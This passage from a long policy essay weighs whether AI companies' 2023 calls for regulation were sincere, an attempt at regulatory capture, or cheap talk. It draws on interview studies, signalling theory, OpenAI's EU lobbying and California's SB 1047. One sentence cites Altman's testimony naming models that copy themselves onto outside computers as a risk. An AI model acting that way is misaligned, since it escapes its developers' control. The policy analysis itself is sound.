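The people making this accusation had interests too. *Snapshot of narratives and frames against regulating AI*, a LessWrong post written soon after an international AI summit, suggested that LeCun and Meta had found it useful to describe the dispute as open source against big tech. That description brought together people who believed in open source on principle, academics who wanted access to large models, and small companies that hoped to make a living by adapting them. The post complained that people who used this argument tended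 to assume rather than show that regulation would favour the leading companies. Like Mowshowitz, it pointed out that the leaders of those companies would also suffer in a disaster.

The author also asked who benefited from Meta's position, and suggested that Meta might be trying to "commoditize the complement", a strategy based on the idea that a company gains when products used with its own become cheap. Microsoft came close to a monopoly on operating systems while many manufacturers competed to sell cheap computers to run them on. Similarly, Meta might want many outside producers to use free AI to make content for its platforms. One commenter found this helpful but objected to the suggestion that Meta wanted a bad outcome. The commenter wrote that executives disagree with one another, and that competition between companies can lead to an outcome none of them chose. The same caution applies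 to claims about what OpenAI "really" wanted. Another commenter wanted to stop arguing about motives and present the dispute as one between overconfidence and caution.

*Reverse regulatory capture*, another LessWrong post, names the tactic of complaining about capture to defeat a rule. Wei and colleagues likewise doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly when they came from companies and seemed to serve the accuser's interests. Their examples included statements by LeCun and by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They also cited the May hearing, at which Altman had warned against burdens that only companies like his could handle. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* counted three camps: open-source developers, closed laboratories and people who wanted a pause. The open-source camp accused the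 closed laboratories of seeking capture, and the other two accused the open-source camp of enabling bioterrorism.

Free-market writers had less at stake commercially, though they tend to distrust regulation whoever asks for it. Crombie and Nicastro argued that OpenAI could protect its profits by improving ChatGPT or by getting the government to keep competitors out, and that it was trying both. They also complained that Altman should have plainly stated any specific fears he had. That was unfair, because although he dodged Blumenthal's question about extinction, in the same session he named models that copy themselves onto outside computers and models that help create biological agents.

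The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the older "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory. When American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. R Street cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists. This version of the regulatory capture argument should worry strategists more than the cruder ones, because it can hold even if they are sincere, as long as someone else profits from their advocacy.

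### Influence over what the agency demands

A licensing law would probably have left the agency to decide most of the details, such as which tests a model must pass, what counts as passing, and who is independent enough to be an auditor. In 2023 the people who knew most about testing frontier models worked for the companies that built them.

Altman's offer to Senator Kennedy to recommend people to run the agency shows how easily influence can begin, although Kennedy had raised the subject and refusing to suggest anyone would have been odd. If the agency had hired a director from OpenAI's list, he could have helped the company without intending any favour. He would have known OpenAI's tests, probably thought them sensible, and used them as the basis for the standard. OpenAI would then have complied from the first day, while a rival with different methods would have had to redo its testing.

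A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they can avoid spending more on compliance while their competitors have to catch up. Ball agrees that regulated firms often shape rules to suit their business, and says the process "need not be a corrupt one", since it can grow out of ordinary contact between officials and companies.

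Organisations that disagree about most regulation share this worry. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes lawmakers who respond to public anxiety, lack expertise, and turn to the companies they mean to regulate. The AI Now Institute wants much stronger rules. Its *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites the research and testing agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and takes them as a sign that the companies had persuaded the government to let industry expertise lead.

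A threshold does not protect against this, because the company is influencing the rules for everyone above the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a waiting period for officials. Other useful safeguards would include civil servants who can run the tests themselves and published reasons for each decision.

Influence of this kind can also make rules weaker. A company that hopes to price out its rivals wants demanding rules, as long as they hurt the rivals more, but one with friends at the agency may ask for an easy test. Critics who call both strict and weak rules capture need to say which they expect, because otherwise no evidence could count against their theory.

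### The safety writers who feared capture

Several strategists worried most about weak rules. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, posted on LessWrong in April 2024, Tabarrok (2024) argued against relying on governments to reduce the risk. A commenter called cousin_it, who had spent years on the problem, asked why anyone who distrusts governments for thinking only as far as the next election would trust firms that think only as far as the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the distant future, because it affects what they can sell their assets for. He gave the example of a farmer about to retire, who won't exhaust the soil if that lowers the price of the farm. He admitted that firms' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but doubted that governments would reliably improve them. The farmer is a poor analogy for a company that risks a catastrophe, because no buyers would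 survive to offer less for the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently left OpenAI, thought the post ignored what supporters of regulation believed. He wrote that they knew regulation often fails or ends in capture, but supported it because they expected a world without it to go even worse. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, answered that hardly anyone had thought much about how capture might increase the risk of catastrophe. A commenter called Orpheus16 said that nearly all the policy people he spoke to had considered it. Ngo replied that he meant the kind of thinking that produces papers, or at least blog posts, and that he hadn't seen any.

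Kokotajlo then said that he had considered capture the most likely outcome, and that this had made him question whether his work was helpful. He feared that rules built on testing models and fixing the problems found would end as a "selective pause" that didn't apply to the big corporations that most needed to pause. He had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this. He preferred to make companies report publicly what their most capable internal systems could do and why they believed those systems were safe. He added that a complete pause was attractive because a simple rule is harder to corrupt than a complicated one.

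Gans expected a licence to stop startups and leave OpenAI in charge, while Kokotajlo expected the rules to leave OpenAI free to continue. Either outcome would suit OpenAI, but a strategist who worried only about the outcome Gans expected would ask for higher thresholds and more exemptions, which might make the one Kokotajlo expected more likely.

### What researchers found

Wei and colleagues carried out the most systematic early study of how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations. Most interviewees were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI. Two authors then classified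 the answers independently.

They define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a company that lobbies successfully for a good rule hasn't captured anything. They note that most commentators on AI use the word in Stigler's narrower sense, for incumbents who support strict rules to keep competitors out. The interviewees named these channels most often:

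| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Officials' deference to executives' expertise and social standing | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

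Only three of the experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One was the economist who thought billion-dollar training runs made the idea irrelevant. Another said AI companies weren't yet pursuing moats because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products, a reason that no longer holds now that Anthropic alone takes in billions of dollars a quarter. The majority feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Most didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence the industry had.

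Seventeen interviews can show which channels experienced people notice, but not how much any channel changed a law. The prompt list may also have reminded interviewees of channels they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. Still, the result is awkward for the 2023 critics, because people who watched lobbying for a living and had no frontier laboratory to defend mostly expected the companies to want less regulation.

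Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined public comments as one channel of industry influence. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI, and used language models to extract the evidence that each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, businesses should have cited more evidence than others did, but they cited less in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Companies may still do so through the private meetings and dinners that Wei's interviewees described, which leave no such record.

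Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examined how companies use safety research in arguments about law. They drew on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how software developers reduce the burden of law by avoiding existing rules or changing future ones. Wu's main example of avoidance was file-sharing networks designed to get around copyright law, and his main example of change was lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can also change future law, by steering officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

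Their best example concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. A company promises to add protections if its model reaches a certain level of capability, and it describes its tests as rigorous to make the promise credible. When a legislature considers making something similar compulsory, the company calls the science of testing immature. OpenAI called it "nascent" in comments to the government in 2023, and Amodei wrote about SB 1047 in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research follows, some of it with company money, and makes the voluntary system look more scientific.

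Both descriptions of the tests may be true, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unreliable for deciding whether the company has broken the law. Yew and Judge compare public statements with the rules under discussion. That method can't establish whether the techniques fail or the companies are lying, and they claim neither. An advocate can still use the comparison to ask a company that calls the science immature what result would make it mature enough for a law.

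They also found that Google asked the European Union in 2021 to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, which later did exempt much of it. Google owns a closed laboratory, so its lobbying for open source conflicts with the claim that big companies want to crush it. The exemption doesn't prove that Google captured the legislators, who may have had their own reasons for granting it.

Metcalf (2025), in a philosophical paper in *AI & Society* (abstract reproduced on Longterm Wiki), is closer to the original accusation. Metcalf warns that powerful organisations could use safety regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves", sets out the injustices this might cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing it. Metcalf wrote that only a few authors had tried to raise the alarm, sixteen months after Ngo made much the same complaint. The paper covers what could happen and doesn't measure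 how often it does. Later writers have been less cautious. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Critics also revived the charge against particular bills that year.

### Whether technology companies ask for moats

The view that calls for licensing were attempts at regulatory capture rests partly on a generalisation about how companies behave, which Ball disputes for the technology industry. He accepts that regulated firms shape rules, but says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". If he is right, Altman's critics were wrong to assume that technology companies behave like companies in other industries.

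Ball's evidence is thin. A footnote says that large technology firms have exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers, and gives Amazon's use of gaps in antitrust law as the example. One company's history can't establish a rule about an industry, and Facebook is an obvious case to check, since Mowshowitz had already named it as a company that asked for regulation. Ball was also arguing for private regulators that companies would voluntarily submit to in return for protection from some lawsuits. But his claim agrees with what Wei's interviewees expected, and the critics of 2023 offered no list of technology companies that had sought licences to keep rivals out.

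His other, more persuasive objection is that AI companies wouldn't be the only ones lobbying the new agency. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all have reason to fear AI, and together they are among the most powerful interests in American politics. They could ask the agency to slow the technology down, or to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work. If a company helped create a regulator to hold back startups, the regulator might hold that company back too. Asking for licensing would then have been risky, and an executive who cared only about profit might reasonably have decided against it.

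### What a company seeking protection would do

If a company wants rules for its own protection, it should support those that cost its rivals more than they cost it. It might favour a low licensing threshold with high fixed costs, standards copied from its own practices, or conditions that open-source developers can't meet. Its support should weaken as a bill exempts more small companies.

A company that wanted licensing to protect its lead would have reason to oppose liability. Damages grow with the harm a product does, and a product with more users can do more harm, so the largest companies have the most to lose. Courts also decide what was careless after the harm has happened, and the company can't help write the standard. Gans and Dickinson, who both feared regulatory capture, preferred to rely on liability for actual harm, although Gans would have added registration. The same company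 would also have reason to resist outside enforcement, whether by auditors it didn't choose or by officials who can test its models themselves and take it to court.

Opposing liability and outside enforcement is weaker evidence that a company wanted regulation to protect its lead than supporting a rule that hurts its competitors more. A company whose calls for regulation were only talk would also oppose liability and outside enforcement, and a sincere one might think a particular liability clause unfair. But a company that was only talking would have no reason to spend money supporting a rule that hurts its competitors more.

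The 2023 requests give mixed support to the theory that big companies seek licences to exclude small ones. Altman wanted high thresholds, exemptions for smaller developers and audits by independent experts, none of which a company trying to keep out competitors should want. IBM saw no need for a new agency and Google wanted to rely on existing regulators, though both were large enough to afford a licence. Microsoft fits the theory best. It rents out computing power, and it proposed that datacentres running the most capable models should need licences too. Smaller cloud providers would have had to meet the same security standards with far less revenue to pay for them. Microsoft also had a reasonable security argument for this, since someone who steals a model's weights can use it without any of its developer's safeguards.

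## The case that the calls were cheap talk

On the cheap-talk reading, the executives may not have wanted Congress to pass any law, even a licensing law that would keep competitors out. Calling for regulation required no sacrifice and made them look responsible, so they would have done it whether they planned to support or oppose an actual bill. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described Altman's testimony as "a smart maneuver" and said that many technology executives had already asked for regulation of their industry. Senator Durbin, by contrast, had called such requests highly unusual. If Quartz is right, one more request is weak evidence of what the executives wanted.

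### Messages that cost nothing

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that costs the sender nothing, binds nobody, and can't be checked by the receiver. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such messages can convey. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. If the two want different things, the sender won't report exactly what he knows. At best he reports a range that contains the truth, and he can be more precise the closer their interests are.

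Suppose the right strictness for an AI law lies somewhere between 0 and 100. The company knows the figure, while the legislature thinks every figure equally likely. The company always wants a law 10 points laxer than the legislature would choose if it knew the figure too. If the legislature believed whatever figure the company reported, a company that knew the answer was 60 would report 50. The legislature would learn to add 10, the company would then subtract more, and soon the reported figures would mean nothing.

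A cruder message can still be credible. The company says "strict" if the figure is above 70 and "lax" if it is below. On hearing "strict", the legislature picks 85, the middle of the upper range, and on hearing "lax" it picks 35. A company whose figure is exactly 70 wants 60, which is 25 away from either choice. Companies above 70 do better by saying "strict" and those below 70 by saying "lax", so none has a reason to lie. But if the company wants a law 25 or more points laxer than the legislature does, even this message isn't credible, and the legislature should ignore whatever the company says.

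Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes, one where sender and receiver want the same thing and the sender can reveal everything, and one where one side's gain is the other's loss and talk is no more useful than babbling. So the 2023 calls could be informative even if the executives gave up nothing by making them, as long as their interests matched the public's. Mowshowitz thought that Altman's did, at least on the question of whether everyone dies. But the companies' interests differ from the public's on who pays for audits, how long a launch has to wait and who is liable for damage, and a bill has to settle all three.

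Real statements are seldom pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, which carries no penalty for lying, and disclosure that others can verify as two ends of a continuum. Congressional testimony is somewhere in between. A witness who knowingly lies to Congress about a fact risks prosecution, but an executive who favours regulation in general and dislikes each particular bill does not.

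### Messages that cost something

A costly signal is an act that is informative because someone without the claimed intention would find it too expensive. In October 2023 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a report on how governments and AI companies can use such signals. One of its authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. CSET defines costly signals a little differently, as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. It describes four kinds:

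- A sender ties its hands by making a public commitment that an audience will hold it to, such as a promise to test its models.
- It sinks costs by paying at the start, for example by building test facilities.
- It takes on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing checks on how it uses its chips.
- It pays reducible costs up front but can recover them over time, as with research into models whose workings are easier to interpret.

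Quek (2020) had set out the same four mechanisms for relations between states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and tested them in experiments. Each could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs helped when the costs were low.

CSET gives licensing and registration requirements as an example of sunk costs, but a company incurs those costs only when it has to comply. Asking for licensing, as Altman did, is at most a way of tying one's hands. He made the request in front of senators and cameras, so people could accuse him of hypocrisy if OpenAI later opposed a licensing bill. The threat of that accusation restrains a company more when an audience can easily recognise a breach. Altman had named no bill, date or fixed threshold, so OpenAI could oppose almost any text and still say that it supported regulation.

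Even an endorsement of a particular bill can be cheap talk. Suppose a law would cost a company $200 million, and endorsing it would earn the company $20 million in goodwill. A company that fears a disaster values the law's protection at $500 million, so it wants the law anyway. A company without that fear would gain only the goodwill. If its endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, the expected cost is $40 million, which exceeds the goodwill, so it stays silent. If the endorsement adds only 5 points, the expected cost is $10 million, so it endorses the bill. With these invented numbers, readers can use an endorsement to tell the two companies apart only if it adds more than 10 points.

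The more a call for regulation raises the chance of a law, the more the company making it stands to lose. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers show good intentions from the same month as the hearing, observed that AI policy interventions often amount to requests for particular signals. Strategists who make such requests should ask for signals that would hurt an insincere company.

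### What it cost to call for regulation in 2023

The companies had little reason to think Altman's request would soon produce a law. Quartz saw no clear path to one at the end of the hearing, and there was still no bill. Congress would have had to create an agency, fund it and agree on what it should test, which normally takes years.

Altman may, however, have been taking a risk when he asked for regulation. The Understanding AI article that called the licensing proposal half-finished also described "a strong, bipartisan appetite in Congress" for new rules. If that appetite was real, a well-received request from the best-known company in the field might have raised the chance of a law by several percentage points. A cautious company that didn't want regulation could have asked for more research, or agreed with IBM that no new agency was needed. Nobody could have known in May 2023 that Congress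 would do so little. Still, even a quick law in the form Altman described would not have affected OpenAI's existing products.

Calling for regulation brought immediate benefits. Senator Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", in his actions as well as his words. According to Quartz, senators treated him as the responsible steward of an inevitable technology, while other technology chiefs had faced much more hostile first hearings. A reputation for caution also helps a laboratory hire people who worry about AI. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, recalled in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe. These benefits don't show that Altman was insincere, because a sincere executive would have gained them too, but they do show that an insincere executive would have said the same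 things.

### What OpenAI asked the European Union to change

The first evidence that people cited for this reading was a set of European Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023) described them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* on 20 June 2023, five weeks after the hearing. The documents concerned the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses, and requires much less of the rest. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a general-purpose model doesn't fit easily into categories like these, because it has no single use.

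Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI seemed afraid of "overregulation", like other big technology companies, and "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September the company sent the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, a seven-page white paper with four main requests.

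| What a draft of the Act said | What OpenAI asked for | What had happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose systems could avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses, but not if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse | Exempt providers that forbid those uses, periodically assess possible misuse and take reasonable steps against it | Parliament's text no longer suggested that such systems were inherently high-risk, and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties |
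| Systems that generate text a person could mistake for human writing were high-risk, as were some that generate realistic audio or video | Drop this and rely on the Act's labelling rules | Parliament's text left it out |
| A "substantial modification" required a new assessment | Exempt changes made for safety, with a duty to undo them if they turned out to do harm | Perrigo reports no outcome |
| AI used in hiring and education was high-risk in broad terms | Cover systems that decide about people, but not those that help draft job advertisements or exam questions | Parliament's text exempted systems that merely assist human decisions |

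Some of these requests were reasonable. In the first, OpenAI correctly objected that a provider would lose its exemption by discovering how people might misuse its system, so the law would reward providers that didn't look. OpenAI also accepted that a system used to make hiring decisions, or as a main input to them, should count as high-risk.

Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI was in effect saying "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that the company boasted of its safety work but refused when anyone proposed making that work a legal minimum. This isn't quite fair, because the white paper's suggested wording would have made regular assessments and protective measures a condition of the exemption. But OpenAI would have escaped the strict rules altogether, and it would have been the first to judge whether its own measures were "reasonable". It was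 also offering to do what it said it already did, so the offer would have required it to change very little.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, reviewed the paper and concluded, "They got what they asked for." The texts largely support her conclusion, but they don't prove that OpenAI caused the outcome. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the main burden on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, and lawmakers had other reasons to rethink their approach after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI would also still face some requirements, because developers in the new category of foundation models would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported that category.

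Moreover, the text that TIME called final was Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council and the Commission, not yet law. Gstrein and colleagues record that France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged it that autumn, and that the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The finished Act has its own rules for general-purpose models and, as Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a narrower category for the most capable. This special tier for frontier models is closer to what Altman had described in Washington than the drafts OpenAI opposed in 2022.

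Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a broader accusation about those last months in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). It wrote that technology companies had publicly called for regulation while in private they "fiercely resisted any form of regulation of foundation models". By its count, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. Its longer report, *Byte by byte* (2023), adds that major member states supported the companies' push. The meeting figure shows who got access but not what each company asked for, and an accusation against tech companies in general doesn't establish what OpenAI wanted.

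In OpenAI's defence, its spokesperson said that European policymakers had asked for the company's views, and that it had explained how it deployed systems like GPT-3 and commented on the draft as it then stood. The spokesperson added that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that the company had since spoken publicly about AI's advancing capabilities. The defence has some force, because OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified. TIME's headline contrasts public calls with private lobbying, which makes the two sound simultaneous. The documents do include a meeting on 31 March 2023, but by Perrigo's account, OpenAI spent it demonstrating ChatGPT's safety features and explaining why it learns by releasing models.

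### The threat to leave Europe

Altman's own remarks are closer in time to his testimony. On 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act. His main worry was that the law might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that there were "technical limits to what's possible", but said that the law was "not inherently flawed" and that the details mattered. DW (2023) quotes him telling Reuters that the draft "would be overregulating", but that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back".

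European lawmakers took this as a threat. The Decoder (2023) reported that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, refused to be "blackmailed by American companies". It also relayed a report that Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the drafting in Parliament, said the new provisions were mostly about transparency and saw no reason for a company to shy away from that. Mukherjee and Coulter reported in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* that Altman tweeted on 26 May that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

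Altman's threat to leave the EU was cheap talk too. Leaving would have meant losing one of the richest markets in the world, while the threat brought only two days of bad press. OpenAI (2026) later described itself as the first American developer to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reports that its global affairs chief also asked the EU to "reset and rethink" its approach. An observer who discounts Altman's request for licences because he gave up nothing by making it should discount his exit threat for the same reason. His retraction shows that he gave way quickly when lawmakers objected, but it doesn't help much to establish which statement he meant.

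### Whether the two positions contradict each other

Opposing a broad high-risk label is logically consistent with supporting licences for the most capable models. The label would have covered GPT-3, which had few dangerous capabilities by later standards, whereas Altman wanted licences only for systems approaching AGI. Someone who thinks that present models are ordinary products and that future ones might kill everyone would take both positions.

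OpenAI's white paper is in some tension with Altman's later statements, though. The company argued in the paper that requiring a new official assessment after each change could delay safety improvements. Eight months later, Altman proposed that models should pass tests before deployment, which would delay improvements in the same way. The positions are compatible because OpenAI had objected only to delaying safety changes, but Altman seemed much less worried about delay in 2023. He had also told Senator Ossoff that an ability to manipulate people's beliefs might trigger a licence requirement, while OpenAI had opposed a high-risk label for systems whose output people could mistake for human work. These capabilities are different, but similar enough that it would be useful to hear OpenAI explain why it treated them differently.

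A more worrying pattern is that OpenAI opposed strict rules that might soon have bound its products but supported strict rules for products it hadn't built. A company that never wanted to be regulated could keep this up for years, because it could always say that the next model was the dangerous one. But a company that sincerely feared only future models would act the same way. Observers can't tell the two apart until a model reaches the capabilities Altman listed or a legislature writes a bill that covers only such models.

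Microsoft had lobbied in Europe for lighter duties on large AI providers and then, in May 2023, endorsed licences for them in America, so it has much the same tension to explain as OpenAI. Google wanted existing regulators to oversee uses of AI, which is consistent with its European position. The European documents are not evidence about Anthropic. For OpenAI, they are good evidence against the view that Altman welcomed regulation in general, but rather weak evidence about his narrower proposal.

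### How far a statement should move an observer

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on "good" and "weak" evidence. Let H be the claim that a company would support a strong, binding bill if one came up, and E the evidence. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)].

Suppose an observer starts out 40% confident in H. Almost any AI company might say that it favours regulation, so let the chance of hearing this be 95% if H is true and 90% if it is false. After hearing it, the observer's confidence in H is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.54), or about 41%, an increase of one percentage point. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how states judge each other's intentions, describes the same intuition that actors with benign and malign plans could equally well take an action that requires no sacrifice.

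The next table repeats the calculation for other evidence, starting from 40% each time. All the chances are invented.

| What the observer sees | Chance if the company would support a strong bill | Chance if it wouldn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general call for regulation | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| Lobbying against a broad rule on current products | 70% | 95% | 33% |
| Support for a particular strong bill that might pass | 60% | 10% | 80% |
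| Opposition to that bill | 40% | 90% | 23% |

The figures for the last two rows allow for the possibility that a sincere company dislikes a particular bill, so opposition to one bill lowers the estimate to 23% rather than nearly zero. Opposition to a second bill with a different design should lower it further, since the company's objections to the first may not apply to it.

An executive who has made a general call for regulation at a Senate hearing is almost certain to repeat it on tour, so nine more such calls should count for very little. Treating all ten as independent evidence would wrongly raise the estimate from 40% to about 53%.

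This example is a little unfair to Altman, because he asked for licences and not every company did. Suppose an observer thinks the sincere, capture and cheap-talk readings are equally likely, and that a company would have a 60% chance of asking for licences under either of the first two and a 30% chance under the third. The request then lowers the probability of cheap talk from 33% to 20% and raises the probabilities of sincerity and capture to 40% each. Asking for licences was therefore more informative than calling for regulation in general, but it doesn't help distinguish sincerity from capture.

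### What each reading predicts

Once observers know what a company did, they can make almost any reading fit, so it helps to write down the predictions first. A fourth possibility, besides the three readings, is that an executive wanted regulation in 2023 and later changed his mind. Altman has since given an account of this kind. The table also covers preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because a company may ask for national rules either to get a stronger law or to get rid of the only laws that exist.

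| | Sincere | Capture | Cheap talk | Views held, then changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concrete bill on frontier models | Supports it, or asks for specific changes and supports it once it gets them | Supports it if it costs rivals more, and dislikes exemptions for small companies | Praises the aim, opposes the text, and finds new objections after amendments | Supports early bills and opposes later ones, with a stated reason |
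| Enforcement and liability | Accepts outside checks and real penalties, while perhaps disputing details | Prefers an agency it can influence to courts and independent inspectors | Prefers voluntary commitments | Accepts them at first and resists them later |
| Preemption | Accepts it if a federal rule at least as strong replaces the state laws | Wants federal rules that suit its own practices | Wants state laws gone, with little or nothing in their place | Moves towards the cheap-talk position only after the change |
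| Politicians turn against regulation | Keeps asking, even at some cost | Keeps asking for the parts that protect it | Stops asking | Changes when its reasons change, which may be before or after the politicians do |

A company's support for regulation is weaker evidence of sincerity when the company risks less by giving it. A company risks nothing by endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing or is certain to pass anyway, or by waiting to endorse one until amendments have removed every requirement that would have burdened it.

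The last two columns are the hardest to tell apart. If a company stops asking for licences just as a new government makes them unpopular, its executives may have learned something or may have adapted to the politics. It helps to ask whether they said what evidence had changed their minds, whether that evidence was new, and whether they still support any rule that their allies in government dislike. An executive who has really changed his mind should also be able to explain why his earlier proposal was a mistake.

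## How the companies acted on California's SB 1047

In September 2023, four months after Altman's testimony, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator who represents San Francisco, proposed a California law on frontier models. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, laboratories would have to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any dangers they found, and they would face strong liability for foreseeable damage. Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. By July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) was reporting "frantic pushback", some of it from companies and executives who had earlier called for regulation.

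### What the final text required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. No known model was that large. The bill also covered models made by further training a covered model, if that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. This addressed Ball's worry that a fixed threshold would eventually cover small firms, because a training run would no longer count once its cost fell below $100 million.

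The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by crimes a model commits with little human oversight. The definition covered similarly serious harms but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

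A developer's duties depended on the stage it had reached:

- **Before training**, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown.
- **Before release**, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
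- **After release**, it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and send an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.

The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The public would see redacted copies of the safety protocol and the audit report, and the attorney general could ask for the full versions. Operators of large computing clusters had to verify the identities of their biggest customers and check whether those customers planned to train a covered model.

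Employees and contractors could report a company to the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe it was breaking these rules. They could also report any model, even one below the threshold, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had broken a law.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones. A court could also award damages, and it could order a company to comply before any harm occurred.

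### What the amendments took out

The June version of the bill had been stricter. According to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), it would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would receive developers' safety protocols, accredit auditors and charge fees. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. This requirement comes fairly close to licensing, although the committee said the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime".

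On 15 August Wiener accepted substantial changes. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that he had dropped the Frontier Model Division, removed the penalty of perjury and changed the legal standard for developers. A company that lied to the state would now face a civil rather than a criminal penalty, as Fortune (2024) noted. The June text had required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, while the final text required reasonable care, a standard from negligence law that depends more on how a company behaved than on what it can promise. The final text also replaced the certificate with an annual audit, so a developer no longer needed an auditor's approval to release a model.

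Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* complained that changes to the bill had partly weakened it. But Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, who opposed the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

### How it compared with Altman's proposal

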